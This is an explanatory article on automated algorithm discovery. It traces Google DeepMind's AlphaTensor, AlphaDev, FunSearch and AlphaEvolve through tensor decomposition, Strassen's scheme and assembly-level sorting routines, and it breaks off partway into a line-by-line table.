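# Algorithm discovery from AlphaTensor and AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve

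## What algorithm discovery is and what is in dispute

Algorithm discovery is the automated search for a procedure that beats the best known one on a stated measure, such as the number of multiplications, the number of processor instructions, or running time. The term also covers the search for a program that builds a mathematical object whose existence proves something. For example, an arrangement of twenty circles in a box proves that twenty fit. Mathematicians call such an object a construction.

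Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the four best-known recent systems in under three years. AlphaTensor (5 October 2022) searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev (7 June 2023) searches for shorter and faster low-level routines, mainly for sorting. FunSearch (14 December 2023) was the first of the four to generate candidates with a language model, and AlphaEvolve (14 May 2025) extended that approach to much larger programs. Google offered AlphaEvolve to some customers in a private preview from December 2025. It opened the system to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026).

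### The four parts of a discovery system

Algorithm discovery systems have four parts: a way to represent candidates, a way to generate them, a rule for choosing which ones to pursue, and an evaluator, a program that checks and scores each candidate without human judgement. A small problem that AlphaDev solved illustrates all four.

The task is to sort three numbers with as few processor instructions as possible. Programmers seldom write these instructions themselves, because a compiler produces them from code in a language such as C++. Each instruction only copies a value, compares two values, or copies a value if the last comparison had a particular result. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, took an 18-instruction routine as the human benchmark, and AlphaDev found one with 17.

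The human routine for sorting three numbers, A, B and C, first compares B with C and puts the smaller one in B's place. Later it finds the smallest of all three for the first position. The shortcut saves a step by finding only the smaller of A and B, which is enough because B is already no larger than C. For example, the first step turns 3, 2, 1 into 3, 1, 2, and the smaller of 3 and 1 is the right number to put first. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, describe the shortcut as a skipped step that looks like a mistake.

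AlphaDev writes each candidate as a list of assembly instructions. Its search can therefore drop a single operation that a C++ programmer would never see, but one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write candidates as ordinary code instead, and often the code generates the desired object. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of more than 200,000 vectors (lists of numbers) generated by a program a few lines long. Searching over short programs is a good way to find a huge object if the object has a pattern, but no short program can produce an object that has none.

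The crudest way to propose candidates is to enumerate every possible program. This is barely feasible for sorting three numbers. Mankowitz's team used it to prove that no program shorter than 17 instructions works, searching roughly 10³² programs. The search took more than three days, even with rules for skipping programs that could not work. The team judged the method infeasible for four or more numbers. Changing an existing program at random takes less computation.

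AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the outcomes of its own actions. AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction at a time. After each addition, it receives a reward based on how well the program sorts a set of test inputs and how short or fast the program is. Over many attempts, the network gets better at estimating which instruction to add next. It doesn't need examples of good programs, but people must define the allowed moves, the reward and the network's inputs for each problem, and each new problem requires a new training run.

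A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text, including program code, to predict what comes next. Given a program and a request to improve it, the model writes a changed version, and the same model can do this for a sorting routine or a warehouse schedule without retraining. It also produces plausible nonsense, so it can't be relied on alone, but it can still propose programs if something else rejects the bad ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim only a modest role for the model in FunSearch, as a source of varied, grammatically valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

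AlphaDev uses tree search to build a candidate algorithm one instruction at a time. Each possible next instruction opens a branch, and there are too many branches for any computer to follow them all. AlphaDev therefore simulates continuations, mostly along branches its network rates highly but sometimes along ones it has rarely tried. It then picks the next instruction at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the simulations visited each branch. The network trains to reproduce those visit counts, so the next search starts from better predictions. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi.

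Evolutionary search keeps a pool of complete candidate solutions and their scores, alters the promising ones, scores the results and returns them to the pool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve this way, with a language model generating the mutations and the evaluator serving as the fitness function. The standard difficulty is that if only the current best candidates are altered, the pool soon fills with near copies, none of which leads to a better candidate. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve therefore both take steps to keep the pool varied.

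To evaluate a program that sorts three different numbers, the evaluator can test it on all six possible orders and count its instructions. For a problem about graphs (networks of points and lines), it might run the candidate program, check that the resulting graph has the required property, and return the graph's size as the score. When programs contain branches (points where the next step depends on a condition), the shorter program is not reliably the faster one, so the AlphaDev team had to time programs on real machines.

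A good score shows that a candidate beats the record but not that nothing better exists, so proving that 17 was the minimum required a separate exhaustive search. Nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3×3 matrices.

The evaluator also determines which problems a system can attempt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to give partial attempts a useful score. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) excludes problems that need manual experiments. This rules out much of laboratory science unless someone first builds a trustworthy simulator.

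| System | Candidate | Source of candidates | Choice among them | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Sequence of moves that reduces an array of numbers to zeros | Network trained for this problem | Tree search | Checks for all zeros; counts moves or times the result on a chip |
| AlphaDev | List of processor instructions | Network trained for this problem | Tree search | Runs test inputs; counts instructions or measures time |
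| FunSearch | One Python function, up to 10 to 20 lines | Codey, a language model for code | Evolutionary search | Runs the program and scores its output on one measure |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Code of up to hundreds of lines, in any language | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro | Evolutionary search | Runs the program and scores it on one or more measures |

The middle columns change a great deal between 2022 and 2025, but the last column hardly changes. In all four systems, people decide what counts as better and a program checks the results.

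### Earlier automated search

Computers were searching for better programs long before 2022. Superoptimisation, in which a computer looks for a shorter or faster program that does the same job as a given one, goes back to the 1980s, as Novikov and colleagues note. The first attempts enumerated programs systematically. Later ones used genetic search, or random changes accepted or rejected according to a cost, and others handed the problem to logic solvers. Mankowitz and colleagues describe one such system, LENS, that ran several of these methods in parallel. It could handle up to 21 instructions, but no branches, and it could not optimise for measured running time. (They were presenting a competitor, though the limits they list are concrete enough to check.)

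Genetic programming is the closer ancestor of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. It evolves a pool of programs by mutation, which alters one program, and crossover, which combines two. Researchers have used it to fit formulas to data, design scheduling rules and discover optimisation algorithms. But they have had to decide in advance which mutations to allow, and a set that works well for one problem often works poorly for others. A language model removes most of that work because it has learned patterns from human-written code and can make changes that a programmer might plausibly try.

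Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept that FunSearch is genetic programming in the broad sense, with the language model as the mutation and crossover operator. They also acknowledge that evolved rules for packing items into bins had already matched, and sometimes beaten, the standard rules of thumb. The new part in 2023 was therefore a much better mutation operator, used inside a loop that specialists in the field would have recognised.

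### Have general models absorbed specialised discovery?

Absorption is the claim that general models take over work that specialised systems used to do. A specialised system here means one whose network, training data and moves all serve one kind of problem. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presents the system as part of a progression from specific domains to a wide range of real-world problems.

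Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* that they had to develop a network architecture suited to matrix multiplication, a procedure for generating synthetic training data, and a way to exploit the problem's symmetries. By contrast, Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reports that most of the experiments took only hours to set up. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve improved on AlphaTensor's results for matrix multiplication.

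It is less clear whether the language model has absorbed specialized search or become one part of it. AlphaEvolve is a search framework around a language model, made up of the prompts (the text given to the model), the pool of candidates, the selection rule and the evaluator. For each new problem, the user still has to supply a starting program and a scoring script, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Google's technical paper calls AlphaEvolve "general-purpose", while Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls it "a specialized AI coding agent". Both labels are defensible, since the model is general but its job inside the framework is narrow.

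AlphaEvolve rewrote a numerical search program, and that program found the new matrix multiplication schemes. This could be described as a general model replacing a specialised system, or as a general model building one. Which description fits better depends on how much of the result could be reproduced with a weaker model, or with a hand-written search and no language model.

### Can the scientific capability come without the general one?

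A government might distrust systems that can do almost any intellectual task, and want new medicines and more efficient chips without them. This is one form of differential technological development, the attempt to speed up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones.

AlphaFold made the hope look realistic. It is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem that had occupied biologists for about fifty years. The version that DeepMind presented in 2020 came close to laboratory accuracy for many proteins, and the work earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold only turns protein sequences into coordinates; it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Like AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, it is narrow because of its training data and the kind of output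 it can produce. The architecture does not explain the limit, since AlphaFold and large language models both use the transformer, a common neural-network design, as Novikov and colleagues mention in passing.

It is debatable how far AlphaFold's example applies to algorithm discovery. AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of protein structures that laboratories had already determined. Algorithm discovery has no comparable archive because it aims to find answers that nobody has. But AlphaTensor and AlphaDev succeeded without one, using reinforcement learning and an evaluator, so missing data cannot be the only obstacle.

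AlphaEvolve fits this picture less well because its candidates come from Gemini, the model family that Google sells for general use. Novikov and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve performs better as the underlying model improves, and Google DeepMind expects it to keep improving as language models get better, especially at coding. If that holds, investment in general capability also benefits this kind of discovery. FunSearch gives some reason to doubt that view. It used a fast code model rather than a stronger, slower one, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on which model they used, provided it had seen enough code. Novikov and colleagues likewise report that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. The reason might be FunSearch's design, which had the model write a single short function at a time, or something about the problems it worked on.

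Answering the question of absorption would not settle the question of separation. Laboratories could stop building specialised systems simply because a general one takes hours to set up on a new problem, while a specialised one takes a research team. The specialised approach would then be neglected but still available to anyone willing to commit a team to it.

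## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

The schoolbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Call the entries of the first matrix a₁ and a₂ (top row) and a₃ and a₄ (bottom row), and number the entries of the second matrix, b, and of the product, c, in the same order. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second:

- c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃
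- c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄
- c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃
- c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal*, showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Saving one multiplication matters because the scheme can be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, which reduces the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices from order n³ to about n^2.81. AlphaTensor searches for schemes of the same kind for larger matrices.

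### Strassen's seven multiplications

Strassen's scheme adds and subtracts entries before it multiplies them. Bläser (2013), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, sets out the seven products, which in the notation above are:

- m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The rest is addition and subtraction:

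- c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₃ = m₂ + m₄
- c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

The second entry is the quickest to check. Expanding m₃ + m₅ gives a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, which is correct.

For one pair of 2×2 matrices of numbers, saving one multiplication isn't worth 14 extra additions. The method is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. Two large matrices can each be cut into four blocks and multiplied with the same formulas, which don't require a times b to equal b times a. Multiplying two n×n blocks in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations, while adding them takes only n², so for large blocks, skipping one multiplication saves far more work than the 14 extra additions create.

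The seven block products can use the same trick in turn. A 4×4 product then takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and an 8×8 product takes 343 instead of 512. For matrices of size 1,024 the count falls from about 1.07 billion to about 282 million. In general, two N×N matrices take about N^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or roughly N^2.81, instead of N³. Strassen bounded the total number of operations, additions included, at 4.7 × N^2.81, against about 2N³ for the usual method. Those two expressions cross at a size of about 85. (The crossover on a real chip can be quite different, because moving data around also takes time.)

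The same argument works for any scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications and doesn't rely on swapping the order of factors. Applied recursively, it multiplies N×N matrices in O(N^(log_n R)) operations, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than that power of N. This is why researchers look for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. The search is already hard for 3×3 matrices, where the best known scheme uses 23 multiplications and the proven lower bound is 19. Bläser notes that only a scheme with 21 or fewer would beat Strassen's exponent.

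Theorists had lowered the exponent much further with other methods, to about 2.373 by the time *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor. But those methods are only worthwhile for astronomically large matrices, so AlphaTensor looks instead for small, explicit schemes that somebody could program.

### From a matrix product to a cube of numbers

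To search for schemes automatically, the team needed a description of matrix multiplication that didn't depend on the numbers in the matrices. They used a tensor, here a three-dimensional array. For 2×2 matrices it is a 4×4×4 cube. One direction lists the entries of the first matrix (a₁ to a₄), another the entries of the second (b₁ to b₄), and the last the entries of the product (c₁ to c₄). A cell contains 1 if the product of its a and b entries is a term in the sum for its c entry, and 0 otherwise. For example, c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, so the cells (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₂, b₃, c₁) each contain a 1. Of the cube's 64 cells, eight contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

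Each multiplication in a scheme also has a cube. Take m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄), which Strassen's scheme adds to both c₂ and c₄. Three lists of numbers describe it completely:

- u = (1, 0, 0, 0), the combination of a's to use
- v = (0, 1, 0, −1), the combination of b's to use
- w = (0, 1, 0, 1), the outputs that receive the product

To fill in a cell of the cube, multiply the matching number from each list. Mathematicians call the result a rank-one tensor and write it u ⊗ v ⊗ w. Strassen's seven rank-one tensors add up exactly to the multiplication tensor. For n×n matrices the general form is

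Tₙ = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ v⁽¹⁾ ⊗ w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ᴿ⁾

Any such sum also gives an algorithm with R multiplications. For each term, the algorithm combines the a's according to u, combines the b's according to v, multiplies the two results, and adds the product to the outputs according to w. Finding an algorithm with fewer multiplications therefore means finding a sum with fewer terms. The smallest possible R is the rank of the tensor.

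The rank of an ordinary matrix is easy to compute, and efficient methods for it are two centuries old. For three-dimensional arrays the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method works well as the array grows. Some earlier programs used numerical optimisation, which adjusts decimal coefficients until the sum is close to the target. This gives an inexact algorithm, and making it exact often took a lot of expert work. Another group used a logic solver on the 3×3 case and found thousands of new 23-term schemes, but only after making simplifying assumptions, and Fawzi and colleagues thought the approach unlikely to scale.

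### The rules of TensorGame

DeepMind's team turned the search for a short sum into a single-player game called TensorGame. The board is the part of the multiplication tensor not yet accounted for, which at the start is all of it. On each move, the player chooses u, v and w, and the game subtracts the resulting rank-one tensor from the board. The goal is to reduce every cell to zero in as few moves as possible.

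The schoolbook method takes eight moves, each of which clears a single 1. Strassen's scheme takes seven, but the first can increase the number of non-zero cells. Opening with m₃, for example, clears the 1 at (a₁, b₂, c₂) but creates three new non-zero cells, so the count rises from eight to ten. Playing m₅ next clears the rest of the c₂ layer but adds two non-zero cells to the c₁ layer, so the count stays at ten. It takes all seven moves to cancel the leftovers. A player that always chose an immediate reduction would end up with the schoolbook eight, which is a good reason to use a method that looks ahead.

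Every move subtracts one point from the score. The team capped the number of moves at 125, the number the schoolbook method needs for 5×5 matrices. A game that reaches the cap with a non-zero board gets a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of what remains. A near miss therefore scores better than a game that ends far from a solution, so the network can learn from its losses before it can win.

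Reaching zero proves that the scheme is correct, because the R subtracted terms must then add up to the original tensor. The algorithm therefore works for every pair of matrices of that size, and no test inputs are necessary. Anyone can check a scheme for a 4×4 product by adding up its terms and comparing the result with the target in all 4,096 cells. Tamara Kolda, an independent consultant who has worked on tensor methods, told Communications of the ACM that this was "a messy way to get to an algorithm that you can't actually verify". Her criticism is wrong about the finished scheme, though it may be fair about the network, since nobody can say why it ranks one move above another.

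### How AlphaTensor chooses a move

AlphaTensor chooses its moves with the same AlphaZero-style tree search as AlphaDev. The obstacle was the number of possible moves, which is at most hundreds in chess or Go but more than 10¹² in most of the interesting cases of TensorGame. For 4×4 matrices, the vectors u, v and w have 48 entries in total, each with five permitted values, so there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or more than 10³³.

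AlphaZero gives every legal move a probability, which is impossible in this game. AlphaTensor's network instead generates a move in pieces, each conditioned on the pieces before it, much as a language model generates a sentence. The search considers only a sample of these moves, 32 per position in the standard set-up. It runs 200 simulations before each move early in training and 800 later.

The team made some smaller changes to suit the game. The order of subtractions doesn't matter, so the search merges positions reached by different orders of the same moves. The network predicts a range of outcomes for each position, and the search uses the average of the top quarter. This optimistic estimate makes sense because TensorGame has no opponent and no luck, and one excellent game is worth more than any number of decent ones.

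The permitted entries were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for ordinary arithmetic, and 0 and 1 for arithmetic modulo 2, where those are the only numbers and 1 + 1 = 0. Using a fixed set of whole numbers keeps the schemes exact. It also lets a scheme found in ordinary arithmetic work in any other number system with the usual rules of addition and multiplication.

### What the team built for this problem alone

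Much of AlphaTensor is specific to decomposing tensors. Its network is a modified transformer that converts the cube into three flat grids, each pairing two of the cube's three directions, and passes information between two grids at a time. This architecture does not depend on the order of rows and columns, because shuffling the slices of a tensor does not change its rank. Fawzi and colleagues found that it used less compute and performed better than standard attention over the whole input.

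Breaking a tensor into rank-one terms is hard, but adding such terms together is easy, so the team created training data by summing sets of random rank-one terms. This gave them 5 million tensors with known decompositions. These examples made up 90 per cent of the training data for the first 10,000 steps and 25 per cent after that, when another 70 per cent came from the system's own games and 5 per cent from its best games. Although the random tensors don't look much like matrix multiplication tensors, training on both kinds worked much better than training on either alone.

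The same multiplication can be written in different coordinates, or bases, which changes the numbers in the cube but not its rank. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 randomly generated bases as well as the usual one. A solution in any of them converts back into an ordinary scheme, so the system only has to succeed in one basis. Using many bases also makes its games more varied.

Finally, AlphaTensor uses sign symmetries. Before each network query, the search randomly shuffles the cube's coordinates and flips some signs, then reverses these changes in the network's answer. AlphaTensor also shuffles and flips its training examples in this way. Flipping the signs of both u and v gives the same move, so the network trains on only one version.

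In the supplement to their paper, Fawzi and colleagues measured what these parts contributed by repeating the search for a 4×4 scheme in ordinary arithmetic, leaving out one part each time.

| Component left out | Multiplications in the best 4×4 scheme |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Optimistic prediction of a range of outcomes | 52 |
| Retraining on its best games | 52 |
| Random sign flips and shuffles | 53 |
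| Random changes of basis | 58 |
| Learning from its own games | 60 |
| Synthetic puzzles | 64 |

Without the synthetic puzzles, the system needed 64 multiplications, the same number as the schoolbook method. So the general recipe from chess and Go, even with the special network and the other additions, produced no improvement in this experiment. The gap between 49 and 64 is hard to dismiss, but the gap between 52 and 53 probably means little, because the team gives only one figure per variant and doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

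The claim that AlphaTensor learned "from scratch" needs qualifying. Fawzi and colleagues say that it started without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms, which is true in the sense that nobody showed it Strassen's scheme. But its designers knew a great deal about tensors and built that knowledge into the network, the data and the search. Communications of the ACM went too far in reporting that the system had "zero knowledge" of the problem.

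Training ran for 600,000 steps on 64 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for machine learning, while 1,600 processes called actors played the games on newer TPU v4 chips. A run took about a week to converge. Kolda also complained that outsiders don't know how much computation the work took or whether anyone else could afford it. The hardware used for a single run has been published, but the main results come from several runs, so the total was larger. Few university groups could have repeated the work in 2022.

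### What AlphaTensor found

The best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. Applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that since 1969. When used recursively, the new scheme lowers the exponent for arithmetic modulo 2 from about 2.81 to about 2.78.

The 47-term schemes do not carry over to ordinary numbers, because a scheme modulo 2 can rely on 1 + 1 being 0. The team tried to adapt them by keeping their structure and changing some of the 1s to −1s. Using a logic solver, they proved that no choice of signs works for any of the schemes they had found. This leaves open whether some other 47-term scheme exists for ordinary arithmetic. In that setting, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications.

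Winograd had already published a method that takes 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but it assumes that ab = ba, which is true for numbers but not generally for matrix blocks. The method therefore cannot be used recursively and gives no bound on the rank.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's largest saving among the small sizes was for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one. The schoolbook method takes 100 multiplications, the best earlier scheme took 80, and AlphaTensor found one that takes 76. This is a record for that shape, but it doesn't make large matrix multiplication faster in theory. Bläser gives a formula for converting a rectangular scheme into an exponent, which is three times the logarithm of the number of multiplications, with the product of the three dimensions as the base. For 76 multiplications and a base of 4 × 5 × 5 = 100, the exponent is about 2.82, slightly worse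 than Strassen's 2.81.

The team also reports improvements for more than 70 larger sizes, with dimensions up to 12. AlphaTensor trained only on dimensions up to 5, so the team built the larger schemes by combining smaller ones, extending a technique that others had developed. For example, to multiply a 5×8 matrix by an 8×10 one, they combined AlphaTensor's 47-term scheme for 3×4 by 4×5 with a known 33-term scheme for 2×4 by 4×5. Using the first scheme four times and the second three times gives 287 terms, down from the previous best of 291. One good small scheme can improve many larger ones, so the 70 records reflect far fewer separate discoveries. AlphaEvolve has since improved on some of AlphaTensor's figures.

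AlphaTensor found more than 50,000 49-term schemes for multiplying 4×4 matrices, all matching the old record. Mathematicians count two schemes as equivalent if a symmetry, such as a change of basis or a swap of the factors, turns one into the other. By that standard, there is only one seven-term scheme for 2×2 matrices, and the only known 49-term scheme for 4×4 matrices had been Strassen's applied to itself. The team proved that at least 14,235 of AlphaTensor's schemes are different from one another and from Strassen's.

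The variety is useful in practice because some schemes combine into larger ones better than others, and some handle rounding errors better. At least one has slightly tighter error bounds than Strassen's scheme applied twice, although the system was not set up to optimise for that.

### Searching for speed on a particular chip

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to running time, so in a separate experiment the team added measured speed to the reward. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct scheme, a server compiled it, ran it on the target chip and returned a bonus based on its running time. The team switched the bonus on late in training because the early schemes were too long to be worth timing.

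The task was to multiply matrices of size 8,192, each cut into 16 blocks, using the chip's standard routine to multiply the blocks. On a TPU v2, AlphaTensor's scheme ran 10.3 per cent faster than standard multiplication, while Strassen's scheme applied twice ran 6.6 per cent faster. A scheme tuned for size 16,384 did better, running 13.5 per cent faster than the standard at that size and 15.8 per cent faster at size 20,480. Fawzi and colleagues reported speed-ups of 10 to 20 per cent across the TPU v2 and Nvidia's V100 graphics chip.

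Both schemes have the same theoretical complexity, so AlphaTensor's advantage over Strassen's did not come from fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor's scheme even does more additions, so a person counting operations on paper would have rejected it. But the compiler can merge those additions with other operations, so they take less time than one would expect from their number. However, the advantage depends on one compiler and one chip. A scheme tuned for the V100 did less well on the TPU, and vice versa.

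These timings leave out the work of cutting the matrices into blocks and putting the result back together. Fawzi and colleagues argue that a low-level implementation could make this work take almost no time, which is plausible, but they did not build one. In their early measurements on graphics chips, the measured advantage of a single scheme over Strassen's ranged from 4 to 11.6 per cent, mainly because the chips change their clock speed as they run. They removed most of this variation by timing the two schemes one after the other. Alhussein Fawzi, the paper's lead author, told Communications of the ACM that the result was a proof of concept and not the same as putting the algorithms into real systems.

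### How far one agent could stretch

A single AlphaTensor agent trained on every combination of matrix dimensions up to 5, with smaller tensors padded with zeros to match the size of the largest. Training on one size helped with others. In arithmetic modulo 2, an agent trained on all the sizes found the 47-term scheme for 4×4 matrices, while an agent trained only on 4×4 matrices found nothing shorter than 49 terms.

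The team traced part of this transfer. A new agent quickly found 47-term schemes for 4×4 when given the solutions to two smaller problems, 3×3 by 3×4 and 3×4 by 4×4, but not when given the solutions to only one of them. The record therefore depended on training on related problems, and a system built for the 4×4 case alone might have missed it.

Any operation that is linear in each of its two inputs can be represented by a tensor, so the game also extends beyond ordinary matrix multiplication. The team used it to find ways of multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The best method known before took about n² multiplications for a matrix of size n. AlphaTensor solved the cases from n = 3 to n = 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in many of the solutions, extended it to every n, and proved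 that it always works. The resulting algorithm takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as before. For large n, no algorithm can do substantially better, because the matrix has about n²/2 independent entries.

People did an essential part of that work. AlphaTensor could only solve one size at a time and could not express a rule for all n. A system that searches over programs can in principle write such a rule itself, since a program can take n as an input.

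Specialists could also need to adapt AlphaTensor for a new kind of problem, even if it was still a tensor decomposition. As a test, the team used AlphaTensor to rediscover the Fourier transform, a standard tool for signal processing, in arithmetic modulo 17. It succeeded for the three sizes they tried, after they had split each move into three, given the network extra inputs to help with the unfamiliar arithmetic, added two penalties to the reward and changed the synthetic data. They knew the answer in advance, so they could tell whether these changes were working.

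Fawzi and colleagues single out the preset list of coefficients as a limitation. If the best scheme for some matrix size needs a fraction or a complex number, AlphaTensor cannot produce it, however long it trains. Changes of basis loosen the restriction a little, because a scheme that uses only coefficients from −2 to 2 in one basis can have other entries after conversion. Some of the 49-term schemes contain −3 and −4, but the entries are still whole numbers because the team chose bases that guarantee it. They suggested that a future system might also search for the list of coefficients, but a longer list makes the game harder. Allowing seven values instead of five multiplies the number of possible moves for 4×4 matrices by about ten million.

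## AlphaDev: sorting routines written in assembly code

AlphaDev applies AlphaTensor's approach to computer code. It treats writing a program as a single-player game, which the player wins by producing a program that is correct and fast.

An assembly instruction names an operation and the registers or memory locations it acts on. Registers are the few storage slots inside the processor. AlphaDev used a small part of the instruction set for x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. A comparison records its result in a flag, which determines whether a conditional move copies its value. A jump sends the processor to another part of the program, which makes branches possible.

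Most of AlphaDev's sorting routines handle only three to five items, but a library's general sorting function uses such routines constantly. Quicksort, for example, repeatedly splits a list into smaller and larger items until it has many very short lists, which the library sorts with a simpler method. Eight years before AlphaDev, *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) wrote out every step of that method without loops or branches. The result is equivalent to a sorting network, a series of compare-and-swap steps that is the same for every input. The new code made quicksort significantly faster, although counting comparisons and swaps had suggested no real advantage. It was faster because modern processors can run several independent instructions at once, and because conditional moves replaced branches, which are slow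 when the processor guesses wrongly which way they will go.

### The assembly game

The state of the game has two parts: the program so far, and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. A move appends one instruction. The game then runs the longer program on every test input and compares the results with the correct answers. Three numbers can come in 13 different orders if ties count, and a branch-free program that only compares and copies values handles all inputs with the same order in the same way. A program that correctly sorts one example of each order will therefore sort any three numbers.

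The reward combines correctness with either a penalty for each instruction or a measurement of running time. Counting instructions takes less computation than timing a program. To check whether instruction count also predicts speed, Mankowitz and colleagues generated and timed sorting programs of different lengths. For branch-free sorts of three to seven items, the correlation between length and running time was 0.98 or higher. For programs that accept any list of up to five items, and so need branches, the correlation was −0.68, meaning that longer programs tended to be faster.

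The team timed each branching program by running it on 10,000 random inputs and counting processor clock cycles. They repeated this many times and took the fifth percentile, because other jobs on the same machine can make a program look slower but rarely faster.

The developers also limited the moves AlphaDev could choose. For example, it had to bring registers into use in a fixed order and could not make two comparisons in a row. Such rules exclude illegal instructions and programs that differ only trivially from one another.

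### A network that reads code and registers

Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev uses an AlphaZero-style tree search and a transformer. One part of its network processes the program's instructions and another processes the contents of the registers and memory, so the network takes into account both the code and its effects. The network can give each possible instruction a probability because there are few enough of them, whereas AlphaTensor has to generate its moves in pieces. AlphaDev needed no synthetic puzzles and learned entirely from its own games.

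AlphaDev's network estimates a program's correctness and running time separately, which worked much better than a single combined estimate when the team was optimising for speed. The search uses the estimated time instead of a measured one, so Mankowitz and colleagues had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs AlphaDev generated.

AlphaDev's training used up to 16 TPU cores and 512 actors and took at most two days, far less than AlphaTensor needed. The team mostly kept AlphaZero's settings apart from the network's design, and AlphaDev needed fewer new techniques than AlphaTensor.

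### Instruction counts and running times

The human benchmarks for fixed-length lists were sorting networks. For variable-length lists, the benchmark checked the list's length and called the matching network. The counts and times in this table come from separate runs because the team optimised for only one of them in each run.

| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Time, AlphaDev | Time, human |
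|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 items | 17 | 18 | – | – |
| Sort 4 items | 28 | 28 | – | – |
| Sort 5 items | 42 | 46 | – | – |
| Sort up to 3 items | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 |
| Decode a number (VarInt) | 27 | 31 | 97,184 | 295,358 |

For inputs of variable length, AlphaDev's shortest programs have 36 to 45 per cent fewer instructions than the benchmarks, but its fastest ones take only 4 to 6 per cent less time. The routine for up to four items has a new structure. It sorts the first three items and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it with a routine that is simpler because the first three are already in order.

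The team also saved three instructions when sorting six items, two for seven and one for eight. For these, it used a modified system with a different network. This system did not start from scratch, because it learned partly from correct but suboptimal programs.

Testing was the main obstacle at these sizes, because seven items can come in 47,293 orders, counting ties. An ordinary sorting network needs to be tested only on sequences of 0s and 1s, and there are just 128 of these for seven items. This shortcut does not always work for assembly code. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every such sequence of four items but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved that the shortcut is safe if certain conditional moves are illegal, so they banned those moves in the game.

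### The swap move, line by line

*Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) describes the standard compare-and-swap step, which takes four instructions. Sorting three numbers takes three of these steps, plus three instructions to load the numbers from memory and three to store them, for a total of 18 instructions.

AlphaDev's saving is in the last two steps. Registers p, q and r hold the numbers A, B and C, and s is spare. The first step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The last column follows the numbers 3, 1, 2 through the code.

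| Line | Instruction | Result | p, q, r, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy p to s | s holds A | 3, 1, 2, 3 |
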